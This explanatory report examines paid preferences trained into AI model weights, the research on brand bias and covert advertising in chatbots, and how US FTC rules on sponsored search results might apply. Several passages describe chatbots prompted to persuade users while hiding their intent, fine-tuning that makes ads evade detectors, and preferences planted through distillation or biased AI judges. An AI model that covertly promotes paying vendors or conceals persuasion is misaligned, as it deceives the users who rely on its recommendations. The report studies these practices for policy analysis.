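# Paid preferences in AI model weights and the law on disclosing paid placement

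## What is a paid preference in a model's weights?

A paid preference in a model's weights is a tendency to favour one company's product, trained into an AI model because of a payment or some other benefit. The weights are the numbers inside a trained model that determine how it responds. An assistant with such a preference recommends the company's product more often, in the same prose it uses for everything else, so there is no separate advertisement to label, as there is on a search page. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom all have rules on disclosing payment behind search results, endorsements and advice. Whether those rules apply to such an assistant, whether anyone could prove a breach, and whether a remedy would work are separate questions.

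### How an assistant is built, and where money can enter

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is called a weight. Training software, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time when the model's output misses its target. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes development as a series of stages. In pre-training, developers run the model over billions or trillions of examples, many of them from the internet, to produce a base model with broad knowledge. In fine-tuning, they train that model further on chosen examples or rewards, such as sample answers to imitate or pairs of answers with the better one marked.

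The developer then builds a product around the model. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and other software. Many such systems have a system prompt, which is standing text that the model receives before the user's message, and retrieval, which fetches documents or listings while the model is answering. Neither changes the weights. The last part is the page that the user sees. The company that offers the product to the public is the deployer, which may be the developer or another firm that rents the developer's model.

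A vendor (the company whose product gains) could pay for influence at every stage. It could pay to add material about itself to the pre-training text, for fine-tuning that gives higher marks to answers recommending it, or for a line in the system prompt. Qiu and Mei (2026) explain in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* that, in retrieval, an advertiser's bid can add to a document's relevance score, so that the model receives sponsored material and writes an answer that looks independent. The vendor could also buy a labelled box on the page. In May 2026, Qiu and Mei surveyed the large companies that sold advertising in assistants and found that they kept it in such boxes.

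A regulator who examined the product afterwards would find very different things:

| Where the payment entered | What remains in the product |
|---|---|
| Displayed page | A labelled unit, apart from the answer |
| Retrieval | A listing in an index, or a bid inside a ranking score |
| System prompt | A line of text about the vendor |
| Word choice during the answer | Steering software beside the model; weights unchanged |
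| Fine-tuning or pre-training | Changed numbers |

Steering a model while it answers is a boundary case. *AdSteer* (2026) describes software that shifts the probability of each next word towards a sponsored brand. Its scoring rule rewards brand mentions and natural wording, and penalises departures from the model's ordinary output. The user would see much the same answers as a user of a retrained model. In *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, Camargo (2026) proves that for any pattern of answers a retrained model might give, some steering rule produces the same pattern from the original model, provided the original could produce those answers at all. An observer therefore cannot tell from the answers alone whether the preference is in the weights. According to Camargo, preference training also leaves no trace in the text a model receives, whereas a hidden prompt may leak and retrieved content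 may be visible.

Contracts, invoices and training files may survive in the developer's records, but even the training files can fail to reveal the preference. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), researchers gave a small open model a preference for the soft drink Fanta, as a stand-in for covert advertising. They gave a "teacher" model a biased system prompt and trained a "student" to match the teacher's word probabilities on text about unrelated subjects. The student picked up the preference even though no training text contained it.

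A commercial version could build on published methods. In *LLM-Auction* (2025), Zhao, Hu and colleagues at Alibaba's shopping platforms fine-tune a model on a reward that multiplies each advertiser's bid by the clicks or purchases its advertisement is likely to win, then adds a term for following the rules on inserting advertisements. The model still receives the candidate advertisements and bids with each query, so an investigator could look for those as well as for changed weights. *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (2026) outlines another method, in which each advertiser gets a small add-on trained for its brand and the operator blends the add-ons into the model at chosen strengths, such as 0.1 for one advertiser and 0.2 for another. An investigator might find those add-ons as separate files, at least until somebody merged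 them into the model.

Payment at one stage can also influence a later one. Wu and Bao (2025) point out in *Advertising in AI systems* that developers train later models on users' reactions to earlier answers. If some of those answers contained sponsored material and nobody filtered it out, the next model may still favour the sponsor, without any record that somebody paid for this.

### The running example

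This example and its figures are invented. A vendor of accounting software pays a developer to fine-tune a general assistant. The developer prepares pairs of answers to bookkeeping questions and marks the answers that recommend the vendor's product as better. The system prompt does not mention the vendor, and the retrieval index holds no paid listing. On questions where several products would suit the user equally well, the assistant recommends the vendor's product in 22% of its answers before the training and 41% after. The assistant shows no advertisement, and every sentence in its answers is true.

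Qiu and Mei supply a way to measure what the vendor bought. They define commercial influence as the effect of an intervention on the process that generates answers: "shifts in output distributions that serve an identifiable commercial interest", beyond what the model would have produced without the intervention. In symbols:

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is the promoted product, u is the user's preferences, and c is the context, such as the question and the conversation so far. P is the probability that the assistant recommends x, or that the user ends up choosing it. π is the intervention, which in the example is the paid fine-tuning, and ∅ is no intervention. The term "do", from causal statistics, means that somebody made the change deliberately. The formula therefore compares two versions of the same assistant and leaves out any other differences there might be between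 users who get different answers.

In the example, the difference is 0.41 − 0.22 = 0.19. Out of 1,000 such questions, 410 answers recommend the vendor, compared with the 220 that would have before the training. The 0.19 is an average, so the training might have raised the rate by 40 percentage points for restaurant owners and hardly at all for freelancers.

The second term, the baseline, is how the assistant would have answered without the commercial arrangement, and it is hard to determine. An earlier version of the model is a poor substitute because developers change many things between versions. The right comparison is a model that had all the same training except the part the vendor paid for, and the developer may never have made one.

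### Four tiers of influence

A recommendation by name is the most visible form of commercial influence. Qiu and Mei sort this influence into four tiers, each harder to observe than the last.

1. **Product mention.** The assistant names or recommends a particular product.
2. **Framing.** The assistant promotes a category or a way of seeing the problem. Someone who complains of tiredness hears about vitamin deficiency before sleep, and a supplement maker has paid for that emphasis.
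3. **Redirection of behaviour.** The assistant steers the user's next step, or its own. A travel agent built on a model that queries Expedia and never Booking.com has settled which hotels the user can see at all.
4. **Shaping of long-term preferences.** Over many conversations the assistant reinforces certain brands, habits or standards of quality, until the user's own tastes have moved.

To analyze framing, Qiu and Mei split the probability that the assistant recommends a product into how often it adopts a given frame X and how often it recommends the product once it has adopted X.

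P(x | u, c) = Σ P(x | X, u, c) · P(X | u, c)

The sum runs over all the frames the assistant might adopt. In the running example, suppose the assistant recommends the vendor in half of the answers that treat automatic bank feeds as the main thing a small firm needs, and in a tenth of the rest. If it adopts that frame 30% of the time, the vendor's share is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 22%. If it adopts the frame 77.5% of the time, the share rises to 41%. The vendor gains its 19 points even though the assistant recommends it at the same rate as before within each frame. A user might discount a product name as a possible plug, but an emphasis on bank feeds is much harder to discount, and Qiu and Mei observe that framing leaves "no localized span to label".

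### Favour that nobody bought

AI assistants can favour some brands even when nobody has paid for it. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, put simple shopping questions to 102 models. They mostly said Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but Brooks when asked to recommend one. Parikh also examined three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. The base models already leaned towards the recommended brands when a sentence took the form of advice. Preference training, the stage that uses pairs of better and worse answers, moved the models further towards the brands the wider group picked, by 11 to 24 points when choosing from a fixed list. Yet in 260,000 of those pairs for one model, the better answer named the brand in question only three times. Parikh suspects, but does not claim to know, that the AI judges that rated the answers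 passed on their own brand preferences.

The jump from 22% to 41% in the running example is therefore not proof of a sale. Ordinary training with no vendor involved can evidently produce a shift about as large as the one the accounting company paid for, though the comparison is inexact because Parikh's measure differs from a share of recommendations.

Models also favour well-known brands. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) reports that these brands take nearly all recommendations when products are otherwise identical, but lose this dominance once the products differ in quality. If so, a trained preference can most affect the questions in the running example, where several products would do and the user has little reason to question the choice. Some of this favour comes from the weights. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) found that assistants with search name a known brand even when no retrieved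 page supports it, while they name a niche vendor mainly when a page they cite supports it.

Self-preferencing is a separate issue, in which a company's system favours the company's own products without outside payment. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) gave models programming tasks that needed an outside service, such as storage or translation, available from several providers. They compared models from companies such as Google and Amazon with three models whose makers had no known tie to any of the providers. The largest gap was for an older Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which chose Google's services 18.8 percentage points more often than the comparison models did, and 39.2 points more often when it worked as an agent on a whole program. The comparison group is essential because a service's popularity alone can look like favouritism. *The Invisible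 Hand* (2025) had already found that code from Meta's Llama strongly favoured Google's services. Catal and colleagues say that their results are not evidence of intent or of a causal mechanism. Parikh's results are mixed as well. Anthropic's models recommended Claude, the company's assistant, in 92% of answers, while other companies' models did so in 15%, but Google's models recommended Google search and Chrome less often than other companies' models did.

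Partnerships can make it hard to distinguish a paid preference from self-preferencing. Catal and colleagues count OpenAI's models as affiliated with Microsoft's services because of the companies' commercial ties. If a developer trained a model to favour a partner because of such ties, "self-preferencing" would be the wrong word, since an outside company would have given something in return for the preference.

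Outsiders can also influence an assistant without the developer's help. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), researchers published posts about a concept they had made up, and 8 of 10 AI search platforms cited the posts within seven days. The researchers also paid for a commercial posting service, and one platform cited the resulting page within an hour. The platform's owner received none of that money and may not have known about the payment. Qiu and Mei match each source of influence with a different response: disclosure for paid advertising, competition law for self-preferencing, and better security against outsiders. Their definition excludes unpaid brand bias because it is part of the baseline.

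### Two hard cases

Suppose the accounting vendor pays nothing but gives the developer 50,000 correct, well-written bookkeeping problems, each worked through in the vendor's own software. The developer trains on them, and the vendor's share of recommendations rises. Some evidence suggests that the make-up of training data can have this effect. *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (2026) studies models that judge whether an advertisement fits a search, a narrower task than an assistant's. Removing a random half of one retailer's training examples barely changed the model's relative preference for that retailer. Removing half of the retailer's examples rated good or fair lowered its rank, although its own score barely moved (59.6% to 59.7%). How the examples portray a company seems to matter more than how many there are.

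Free data benefits the developer, so the gift can be a commercial arrangement even if no money changes hands. Whether the result is a paid preference depends on why the developer ran the training, and the formula measures only the size of the effect. If the developer ran the training because the vendor offered the data, the case looks like the running example, with data in place of money. If the developer had collected the same problems from public manuals, the case would look like ordinary learning from the internet, though the vendor's share might rise by just as much.

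In a licensing deal, by contrast, the developer pays the publisher. The Decoder's *OpenAI thinks it knows what media is "high quality"* described an OpenAI programme that offered selected publishers money and prominent display in ChatGPT in return for current content and archives to train on. Training on the archives can affect the model's weights, while the display depends on retrieval and page design. According to Press Gazette, the Guardian has a deal that compensates it when ChatGPT uses its journalism in summaries and extracts. *Revealed* (2026), an analysis by the British think tank IPPR, found that the Guardian was a source for 58% of ChatGPT's answers to news questions, far more than any other outlet.

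IPPR's numbers do not show that the deal bought the Guardian mentions in ChatGPT, but they do not rule it out. The Guardian also came first in Google's Gemini, at 53%, and with 100 questions, the five-point gap between the two could easily be chance. The BBC, an obvious rival, had tried to keep AI companies away from its content and did not appear in ChatGPT's answers at all, which left more room for other publishers. A publisher that receives prominent display as a term of its contract has plainly received something of commercial value.

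Disclosure rules assume that someone can identify the paid item and label it so that readers can tell it from the unpaid items around it. In the running example, the assistant recommends the accounting vendor in 410 of every 1,000 answers, at least 190 of them because of the payment, but no one can tell from a single answer whether it is one of those 190 or more. Without any labels, the arrangement would be entirely concealed, but labels on all 410 answers could be wrong more than half the time. A regulator also can't object that the assistant said something false, since every sentence was true. The vendor paid for an increase in the probability of being recommended, so a developer required to put a label beside the advertisement would not know which answers to label.

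## What is known about paid influence inside assistants' answers?

As of late 2026, the large assistants that carry advertising label their ads and show them beside their answers. Neither the companies' documents nor the studies of them record a vendor paying to change what a general assistant recommends. The evidence that this could happen comes from experiments in which researchers trained and prompted models to promote products, and many users did not notice.

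### What the companies promise

Qiu and Mei compared the companies' official documents as of May 2026:

| Assistant | Where paid content appears | What the company states |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Below the answer, on the Free and Go plans | Ads carry a label and do not influence answers |
| Microsoft Copilot | Below the answer | An "ad voice" explains how the ad relates to the conversation |
| Google AI Overviews | Above, below and, in some markets, within the overview | Ads come from existing campaigns, through the existing auctions |
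| Perplexity | Nowhere in its product listings | Advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products |
| Claude | Nowhere | Advertisers do not influence responses, and there are no unsolicited product placements |

Google places advertisements closest to its answers. Meta is harder to classify. Its assistant has a shopping mode, and Meta may use people's conversations with it to personalise advertising across its platforms, but in its documents Meta does not disclose any paid placement in the assistant's answers.

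OpenAI began showing ads to logged-in adults in the United States in February 2026. It matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past reactions to ads. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". Read narrowly, this covers only the labelled ads. The accounting vendor in the running example submits no ad, so no ad influences the answer. But OpenAI also says that it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user and that they "remain independent and unbiased". A paid fine-tuning run would contradict both statements. Anthropic's wording for Claude is harder to read this narrowly, because it rules out influence by advertisers and not just by ads.

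OpenAI has repeated this promise while changing other rules. In February it kept ads away from sensitive subjects such as health. By August it was allowing some health and finance ads, and its rules had changed four times since March, according to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. Its advertising business has also grown quickly, reaching an annual revenue rate of $1 billion by the end of August, with tens of thousands of advertisers, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). A paid preference would be worth most on questions with direct commercial intent. An OpenAI executive estimated that these make up around 20% of the questions people ask ChatGPT, as AdExchanger reported from the company's first appearance at the Cannes advertising festival.

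In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents. Someone who clicks an ad in ChatGPT can talk to an agent that the business sponsors. 최 (2026) reported on a Korean news site, in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험*, that the test involves some US advertisers and that users can ask the agent about a product's specifications and uses. The conversation is clearly labelled as advertising, and OpenAI says it keeps the conversation separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier chats. The model does speak for a paying company, but to users who have clicked on an ad to reach it. If a developer later trained its general model on such conversations, some of the sponsor's influence could carry over in the way Wu and Bao describe.

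*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) discusses who sees ChatGPT's ads, drawing on a large study by the three outside researchers and Ro Encarnación. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* gives the study's method and figures. The researchers set up 91 simulated accounts to represent users of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups, and used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations. They collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, about one ad for every 35 conversations. Retail and information companies accounted for roughly 57% of the ads.

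Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to get ads. The odds fell by about 2% for each additional $1,000 of median household income, so a $20,000 gap corresponds to odds about a third lower. The researchers could not say why. They found no significant link with race, though their sample was too small to settle that. They also found that the ads were clearly separated from the text of the answers, which supports what OpenAI says about the page layout. This can't establish that the answers are independent, since a payment could change the text without changing the ad box.

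### Has anyone sold the answer itself?

Qiu and Mei know of no publicly documented system in commercial use that discloses an open auction for sponsored content inside the generated text. Their survey ends in May 2026 and relies on public documents, where a private fine-tuning contract would be unlikely to appear. The lack of a known case is therefore only weak evidence that no such contract exists.

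The closest documented arrangement to paid influence is OpenAI's programme for publishers, which The Decoder described. The programme makes a publisher more visible, but it is not evidence that anyone paid to have a product recommended.

Advertising can also reach a model through tools that other companies run. *Ads for Agents* (2026) measures servers that deliver ads through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. Like retrieved text, these ads do not change the model's weights.

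### Preferences that need no sponsor

With no payment involved, the models Parikh tested mostly agreed on which brand to recommend. In 26 of 42 product categories, the brand they recommended most often was not the one they named most often. For example, they named Chrome most often among browsers but recommended Firefox, and named Delta most often among airlines but recommended Singapore Airlines. In a spot check, Claude Opus 5.5 could search the web on all 42 questions but never did, so its picks came from the weights.

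Preference training also affects choices that don't involve brands. When asked to choose a sauce, the base version of OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, gave pesto a 5% probability. After preference training, the model gave pesto a 67% probability.

Parikh also tested whether AI judges pass on their own brand preferences. Tulu 3 8B, another open model, was trained on answers that GPT-4o had rated. Where GPT-4o recommended a different brand from the one Tulu's base model favoured, preference training moved Tulu towards GPT-4o's brand by 8 percentage points (90% interval 2 to 14). The test is approximate, because Parikh had to query a later release of GPT-4o than the one that rated the answers. If judges do pass on their preferences, a developer could plant one by biasing the judge.

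Unpaid favouritism is even more concentrated in programming. *The Invisible Hand* examined 20,026 pieces of code from seven models and scored each task with a Gini index, which is near 0 when the code uses providers equally and near 1 when it nearly always uses the same one. For speech recognition, the average score was 0.91, and more than 78% of the code used Google's services.

### Building a preference on purpose

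Training can give a model a preference for a product, as in the Fanta experiment, and can also teach it to hide advertising. *JU-NLP at Touché* (2025), an entry in a research competition, describes fine-tuning an open model in about 30 steps to weave ads into its answers so that they are harder for automatic detectors to spot. A vendor like the accounting company wants a lasting preference like the one for Fanta, and the competition entry suggests that the same developer could make that preference read naturally with little extra training.

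Putting an instruction in the prompt is cheaper still. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment in which Addison Wu and colleagues gently nudged 23 leading models towards a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Most of the models recommended it. *Just Ask for a Table* repeats the experiment on twelve models and finds that a user's request for a table, about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) long, is a simple defence.

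This defence might not help the user in the running example much. A table presumably helps because it shows a bad price next to a good one. But the accounting vendor's product is as suitable as its rivals on the questions that the training affects, so the table would show several reasonable products and the assistant would still have to pick one.

### Auctions over generated text

Researchers have also proposed auctioning space or influence in generated text. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the proposals by what advertisers bid on. In some, such as Zhao and colleagues' *LLM-Auction*, advertisers bid repeatedly while the model is writing, to have their content come next. In others, they bid once for a whole question or answer. Bidding during the writing slows the assistant down and can produce ads that are hard to recognise. Both approaches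 typically let advertisers see what users have typed.

Xu and colleagues' own design keeps the ad out of the prose. The model first writes an answer with no advertising in it. Advertisers' ready-made ads then compete for the gaps between passages. Advertisers bid in advance on broad genres, such as hotels or airlines, and the platform estimates how well each genre fits each gap:

w(i, j) ≈ Σ v(i, g) · P(g | j)

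Here w(i, j) is what gap j is worth to advertiser i, v(i, g) is the average value to that advertiser of appearing in genre g, and P(g | j) is the probability that the genre suits the text around the gap. The sum runs over all genres. If the accounting vendor values an appearance at $2.00 in business software and $0.50 in banking, and a gap after a paragraph on invoices fits those genres with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the gap is worth 0.7 × 2.00 + 0.3 × 0.50, or $1.55. Each winner pays what its presence costs the other bidders, which gives advertisers little reason to misstate their values. With 100,000 simulated advertisers and 100 gaps, a laptop cleared the auction in about 1.25 seconds.

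An advertisement sold this way remains a separate block, so the platform can label it, and every answer that contains one has a bid on file, unlike in the running example.

In Xu and colleagues' April 2025 survey of 48 people, 64.6% called ads in a model's responses unacceptable and 4.2% called them acceptable. The survey was small and took place before ChatGPT had any ads, but hidden influence was already a common worry, with more than a third of the written responses raising trust or objectivity.

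### Do people notice, and do labels help?

In the main experiments on users, researchers either prompted a model to include advertising or inserted it into a finished answer. None of the experiments tested a preference trained into the weights, so they are evidence about such preferences only by analogy.

*Commercialized Generative AI* (2023) describes asking GPT-4 and the chatbot YouChat to blend ads into text on unrelated subjects. Even readers who had not been told to look for advertising spotted the ads easily.

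A year later the ads were harder to spot. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave 179 US adults a chatbot for writing and planning tasks, in sessions of about half an hour, and told them the study was about its personality. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 and showed no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads, which made six groups of about 30 people. In the groups with ads, the researchers prompted the model to work a product matching the user's interests into its answers. Labelled answers had a small blue "Sponsored" link at the bottom right.

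About half of the participants who were shown the label said they had not noticed it, and only a handful clicked on it. Several asked the chatbot about the ads instead. Across the groups with ads, 67% to 88% of participants noticed products or brands, but fewer realised they were looking at advertising. One participant felt that the chatbot "was just giving suggestions". Participants rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers with no ads. When the ads were labelled, they found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive.

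The label evidently mattered to some people, even though half missed it. Groups of 30 are too small to measure small differences reliably. The chatbot advertised in every answer where the product was remotely relevant, and Tang and colleagues warn that less frequent ads might be even harder to identify.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied choices rather than ratings. They had 2,012 frequent e-book readers pick a book to receive from a real catalogue of Kindle titles. They marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored, so there was no reason for sponsored books to be better or worse, and a reader choosing blindly would pick one about 20% of the time. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

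| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

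A participant's detection score is the share of the books they identified as promoted that were in fact sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scores zero. When the chatbot tried to persuade without a label, 22.3% of participants noticed something, and their identifications were right about 80% of the time. Multiplying these two figures gives the 17.9% in the table. The score is low mainly because most participants did not suspect the chatbot, since those who did could usually tell which books it was promoting.

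Putting sponsored books first in the chat made no significant difference compared with the search page, so the large effect came from what the model wrote about them. Hiding the intent reduced the sponsor's sales somewhat, but its share was still about twice what chance would give. The hidden-intent condition is the closest to the running example, since a developer with a secret arrangement would not want users to notice. The resemblance between 40.7% and the example's 41% is a coincidence, since the first measures what people chose and the second what the assistant recommended. The experiment could overstate or understate the influence of a fine-tuned assistant. An assistant that only names the vendor more often might influence people less than a chatbot instructed to persuade, but one whose training rewarded actual sales might learn to persuade without being instructed to.

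The share choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, a difference that was not statistically significant. This doesn't rule out an effect, because the published standard errors imply that the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. Even a 12-point fall would leave the share choosing sponsored books far above the 20% expected by chance.

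After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups, so the people the chatbot had persuaded valued their books about as much as everyone else did. The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and offered the choice again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, including the one that had seen labels throughout. Salvi and colleagues suspect that many people saw the labels but did not consider them when judging whether the chatbot was biased.

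Where an ad appears also affects how people react to a label. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, took 258 conversations and put the same ad before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it, with and without a "Sponsored" marker. Human annotators made 18,576 judgments, comparing the versions in pairs on six questions, such as which read more smoothly and which they preferred overall. They tended to dislike the positions where the ad was easiest to see. The marker shifted their preference towards the end of the response, where an ad may get less attention. A company that designed its disclosures around user ratings could therefore end up with labels that few people read.

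Ai and colleagues also tested whether eight leading models could replace the annotators. Even the most consistent models reversed about a quarter of their decisions when the two versions swapped places, and the models' preferences differed systematically from people's. A company that wants to know how users react to an ad or a label therefore still has to ask users.

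## Do US rules on sponsored search results apply?

No US federal statute or binding rule specifically covers sponsored search results. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, relies on a general ban on deception, and since 2002 it has explained in letters, policy statements and blog posts how the ban applies to paid results. The ban very probably covers the running example, but much of the advice on how to comply does not fit the example, because FTC staff wrote it for lists in which each result is either paid or unpaid.

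### Section 5 and the deception test

Under Section 5 of the FTC Act, businesses may not engage in "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". In its 1983 Policy Statement on Deception, the FTC explained what it takes "deceptive" to mean. It looks for:

1. a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead;
2. a consumer who is acting reasonably in the circumstances; and
3. materiality, meaning that the matter is likely to affect what the consumer does or decides about a product.

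The FTC can find a practice deceptive if it would mislead a significant minority of reasonable consumers. It does not have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone, or that anyone was actually misled. Failing to disclose something can also be deceptive. The FTC's 1983 examples include selling systematically defective products without adequate disclosure.

Unfairness is a separate ground. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. Unfairness would be hard to show in the running example because the vendor's product suits the users as well as competing products do, so someone who follows the recommendation may lose very little.

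The FTC's documents differ in legal weight. A formal trade regulation rule binds companies, and the FTC can seek civil penalties from those that break it. Policy statements aren't binding in this way. The FTC describes the 1983 statement as an interpretation of its authority under Section 5, and it must still prove a breach of Section 5 in each case. Staff letters and guides carry even less weight. The FTC presents its guide to native advertising (ads made to resemble the material around them) as informal staff guidance. The search engine letters are evidence of how the FTC's staff read the statute, but they don't bind developers, and a court could read the statute differently.

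### Search engines and the expectation of relevance

In July 2001 Commercial Alert, a consumer group, complained to the FTC that seven companies, including Microsoft and AOL Time Warner, were putting ads in their search results without saying so. The US guidance originated in the FTC staff's reply, *Complaint Requesting Investigation of Various Internet Search Engine Companies* (2002). The staff defined paid placement as any programme in which a website can pay for a higher ranking, so that relevance alone does not decide its position.

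They argued that people could reasonably expect any search engine to rank results by relevance, because search engines had always done so, using algorithms or other objective criteria. An engine that inserted paid results might therefore have to disclose that they were paid for to avoid deceiving people, even if it had never promised impartial results.

The staff also drew on older cases about disguised advertising. The FTC had acted against the makers of television programmes that were really commercials, and against a publisher whose advertisement looked like an independent magazine article. All of these cases ended in settlements called consent orders.

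On materiality, the staff had a Consumers Union survey, which found that 60% of US internet users had not heard that some search engines took fees for prominent listings. Once told of the practice, 80% said it was important for an engine to disclose it. A clear disclosure would make no difference to 56%, but 30% said it would make them less likely to use the engine.

The staff wanted labels that showed a result was paid for. Eleven of the twelve search sites that the seven companies ran already set their paid results apart. The staff considered "Sponsored Links" a step in the right direction but found "Products and Services" and "Spotlight" too ambiguous. They recommended no formal action but said this decision did not settle whether the companies had broken the law.

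Two years later, *Regulation of Paid Listings in Internet Search Engines* (Sinclair, 2004) proposed that the FTC regulate these listings. In 2012, a journalist whom Commercial Alert had cited in its complaint published *A Letter To The FTC Regarding Search Engine Disclosure Compliance* on Search Engine Land. He asked the FTC to review compliance because it seemed to be failing to enforce its own guidance. The FTC responded to such requests in June 2013 with more letters, sent to seven general search engines, including Google and Bing, and to 17 engines that specialised in shopping, travel or local business.

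The staff had seen compliance decline since 2002 and now gave more detailed guidance. They said a label should state plainly that a result is advertising, be large enough to notice and sit "near the search result (or group of search results) that it qualifies", as quoted in eWeek's *Google, Other Search Engines Put on Notice by FTC*. The same principle would apply to future forms of search, such as voice assistants. An engine that reads its results aloud should also make the disclosure aloud, at a volume and pace that ordinary listeners can follow. Search Engine Land's *FTC Updates Search Engine Ad Disclosure Guidelines After “Decline In Compliance”* also covers this point.

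The guidance's voice example resembles a chatbot, which often gives one recommendation instead of a list. But the operator of a search engine that reads out a paid restaurant listing knows that the listing is paid, while the developer in the running example does not know this about any particular answer.

A short cover letter to the specialised search engines is more flexible. In it, the FTC's then associate director for advertising practices (Engle, 2013) asked them either to distinguish advertising from natural results or to "otherwise make clear" if results depended at least in part on payment by a third party. The second option concerns how the service produces its results in general, so a developer could follow it without identifying individual paid answers.

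### Paid inclusion

In 2002, some companies paid search engines to include their pages in the index, the pool of pages from which an engine draws its results, or to have the engine's software visit their sites more often or read more of their pages. The FTC's staff called this paid inclusion. It did not buy a position in the results. Paid inclusion is the earlier practice most similar to paid training, because in both cases the payment changes the material the system can draw on.

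What the staff expected depended on the effect:

| Effect of the payment | What the staff wanted |
|---|---|
| More sites in the index, with no distortion of rankings | A clear description of how the engine selects sites |
| Distorted rankings | Prominent disclosure of the programme or of its impact |
| An index made up entirely of paying sites | Adequate disclosure of that fact |

The FTC staff thought that paid-inclusion programmes that did not distort rankings could benefit consumers by giving them more choice, and that an engine might even advertise the lack of distortion. The letter was less clear about how much these programmes had to disclose. According to ClickZ's *The FTC and Disclosure, Part 2*, all the major engines that sold inclusion maintained that it brought no ranking advantage, which would have exempted them if only programmes that distorted rankings had to be disclosed.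 An FTC official told ClickZ that they should disclose it anyway. The staff had found that, among the companies named in the complaint, none that used paid inclusion was disclosing it adequately.

The vendor that gives a developer 50,000 worked bookkeeping problems is in much the same position as a website that pays for deeper coverage. It supplies more material about itself but is not promised a recommendation. Whether the gift distorts the assistant's choices is a factual question that Qiu and Mei's formula is designed to answer. The gift may not distort them, since the number of examples made little difference in the study of advertising relevance models.

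In the running example, the sole purpose of the payment is to produce the distortion. The payment works through training material, as in paid inclusion, but the payer gets something closer to paid placement. The staff wanted disclosure in either case, so a developer would gain little by arguing over which category applies.

The form of disclosure matters more. For paid placement, the staff wanted a label on each paid result or group of results, while for paid inclusion they wanted an easily found explanation that let consumers discern the programme's impact on the results. A developer could give such an explanation by telling users that an accounting software company paid for part of the assistant's training, and that the assistant now recommends the company's product in 41% of relevant answers instead of 22%. The developer would not need to know which answers the payment had changed, but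 it would need a baseline for the 22% figure.

### Advertising in disguise and rankings for sale

The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2016), adopted in December 2015, applies the deception test to advertising that resembles other content. Under the statement, an advertisement is deceptive if its format leads reasonable people to believe that it is independent or impartial, or that it comes from someone other than the advertiser, and if that belief is likely to affect their decisions. An advertisement can be deceptive in this way even if all its claims about the product are true.

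The statement covers only commercial speech within the FTC's authority. To decide what is commercial, the FTC uses factors from a 1988 case against the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds, such as whether the message is about a particular product and whether somebody paid for it. A developer might argue that its assistant's answers are closer to a reviewer's opinions. That argument is weak when the assistant names a product because the vendor paid, but the assistant would have named the same product in 220 of every 1,000 answers without payment. The vendor also wrote none of the text, whereas a sponsor typically writes or orders a disguised advertisement.

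The FTC has acted against a comparison website where payment changed the ranking itself. LendEDU ranked lenders that refinanced student loans and gave them star ratings. It described this content as "objective" and "unbiased", according to the FTC's *LendEDU; Analysis To Aid Public Comment* (2020). It also claimed that its ratings were "completely objective and not influenced by compensation in any way", according to the complaint, quoted in Delaware Business Now's *Feds sue Delaware-founded LendEDU over rating, endorsement practices* (2020).

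The FTC alleged that LendEDU "sold its rankings to the highest bidder", giving higher positions and better ratings to companies that paid. According to a Mondaq commentary on the case, the FTC also alleged that LendEDU touted fake reviews of its service, which employees, relatives and friends had written without using it.

LendEDU settled with the FTC, which required it to pay $350,000 and barred it and its operators from misrepresenting the objectivity of their rankings, the influence of payment on their content, or their ties to the companies they covered. The commissioners approved the final order 4–0, with one not participating.

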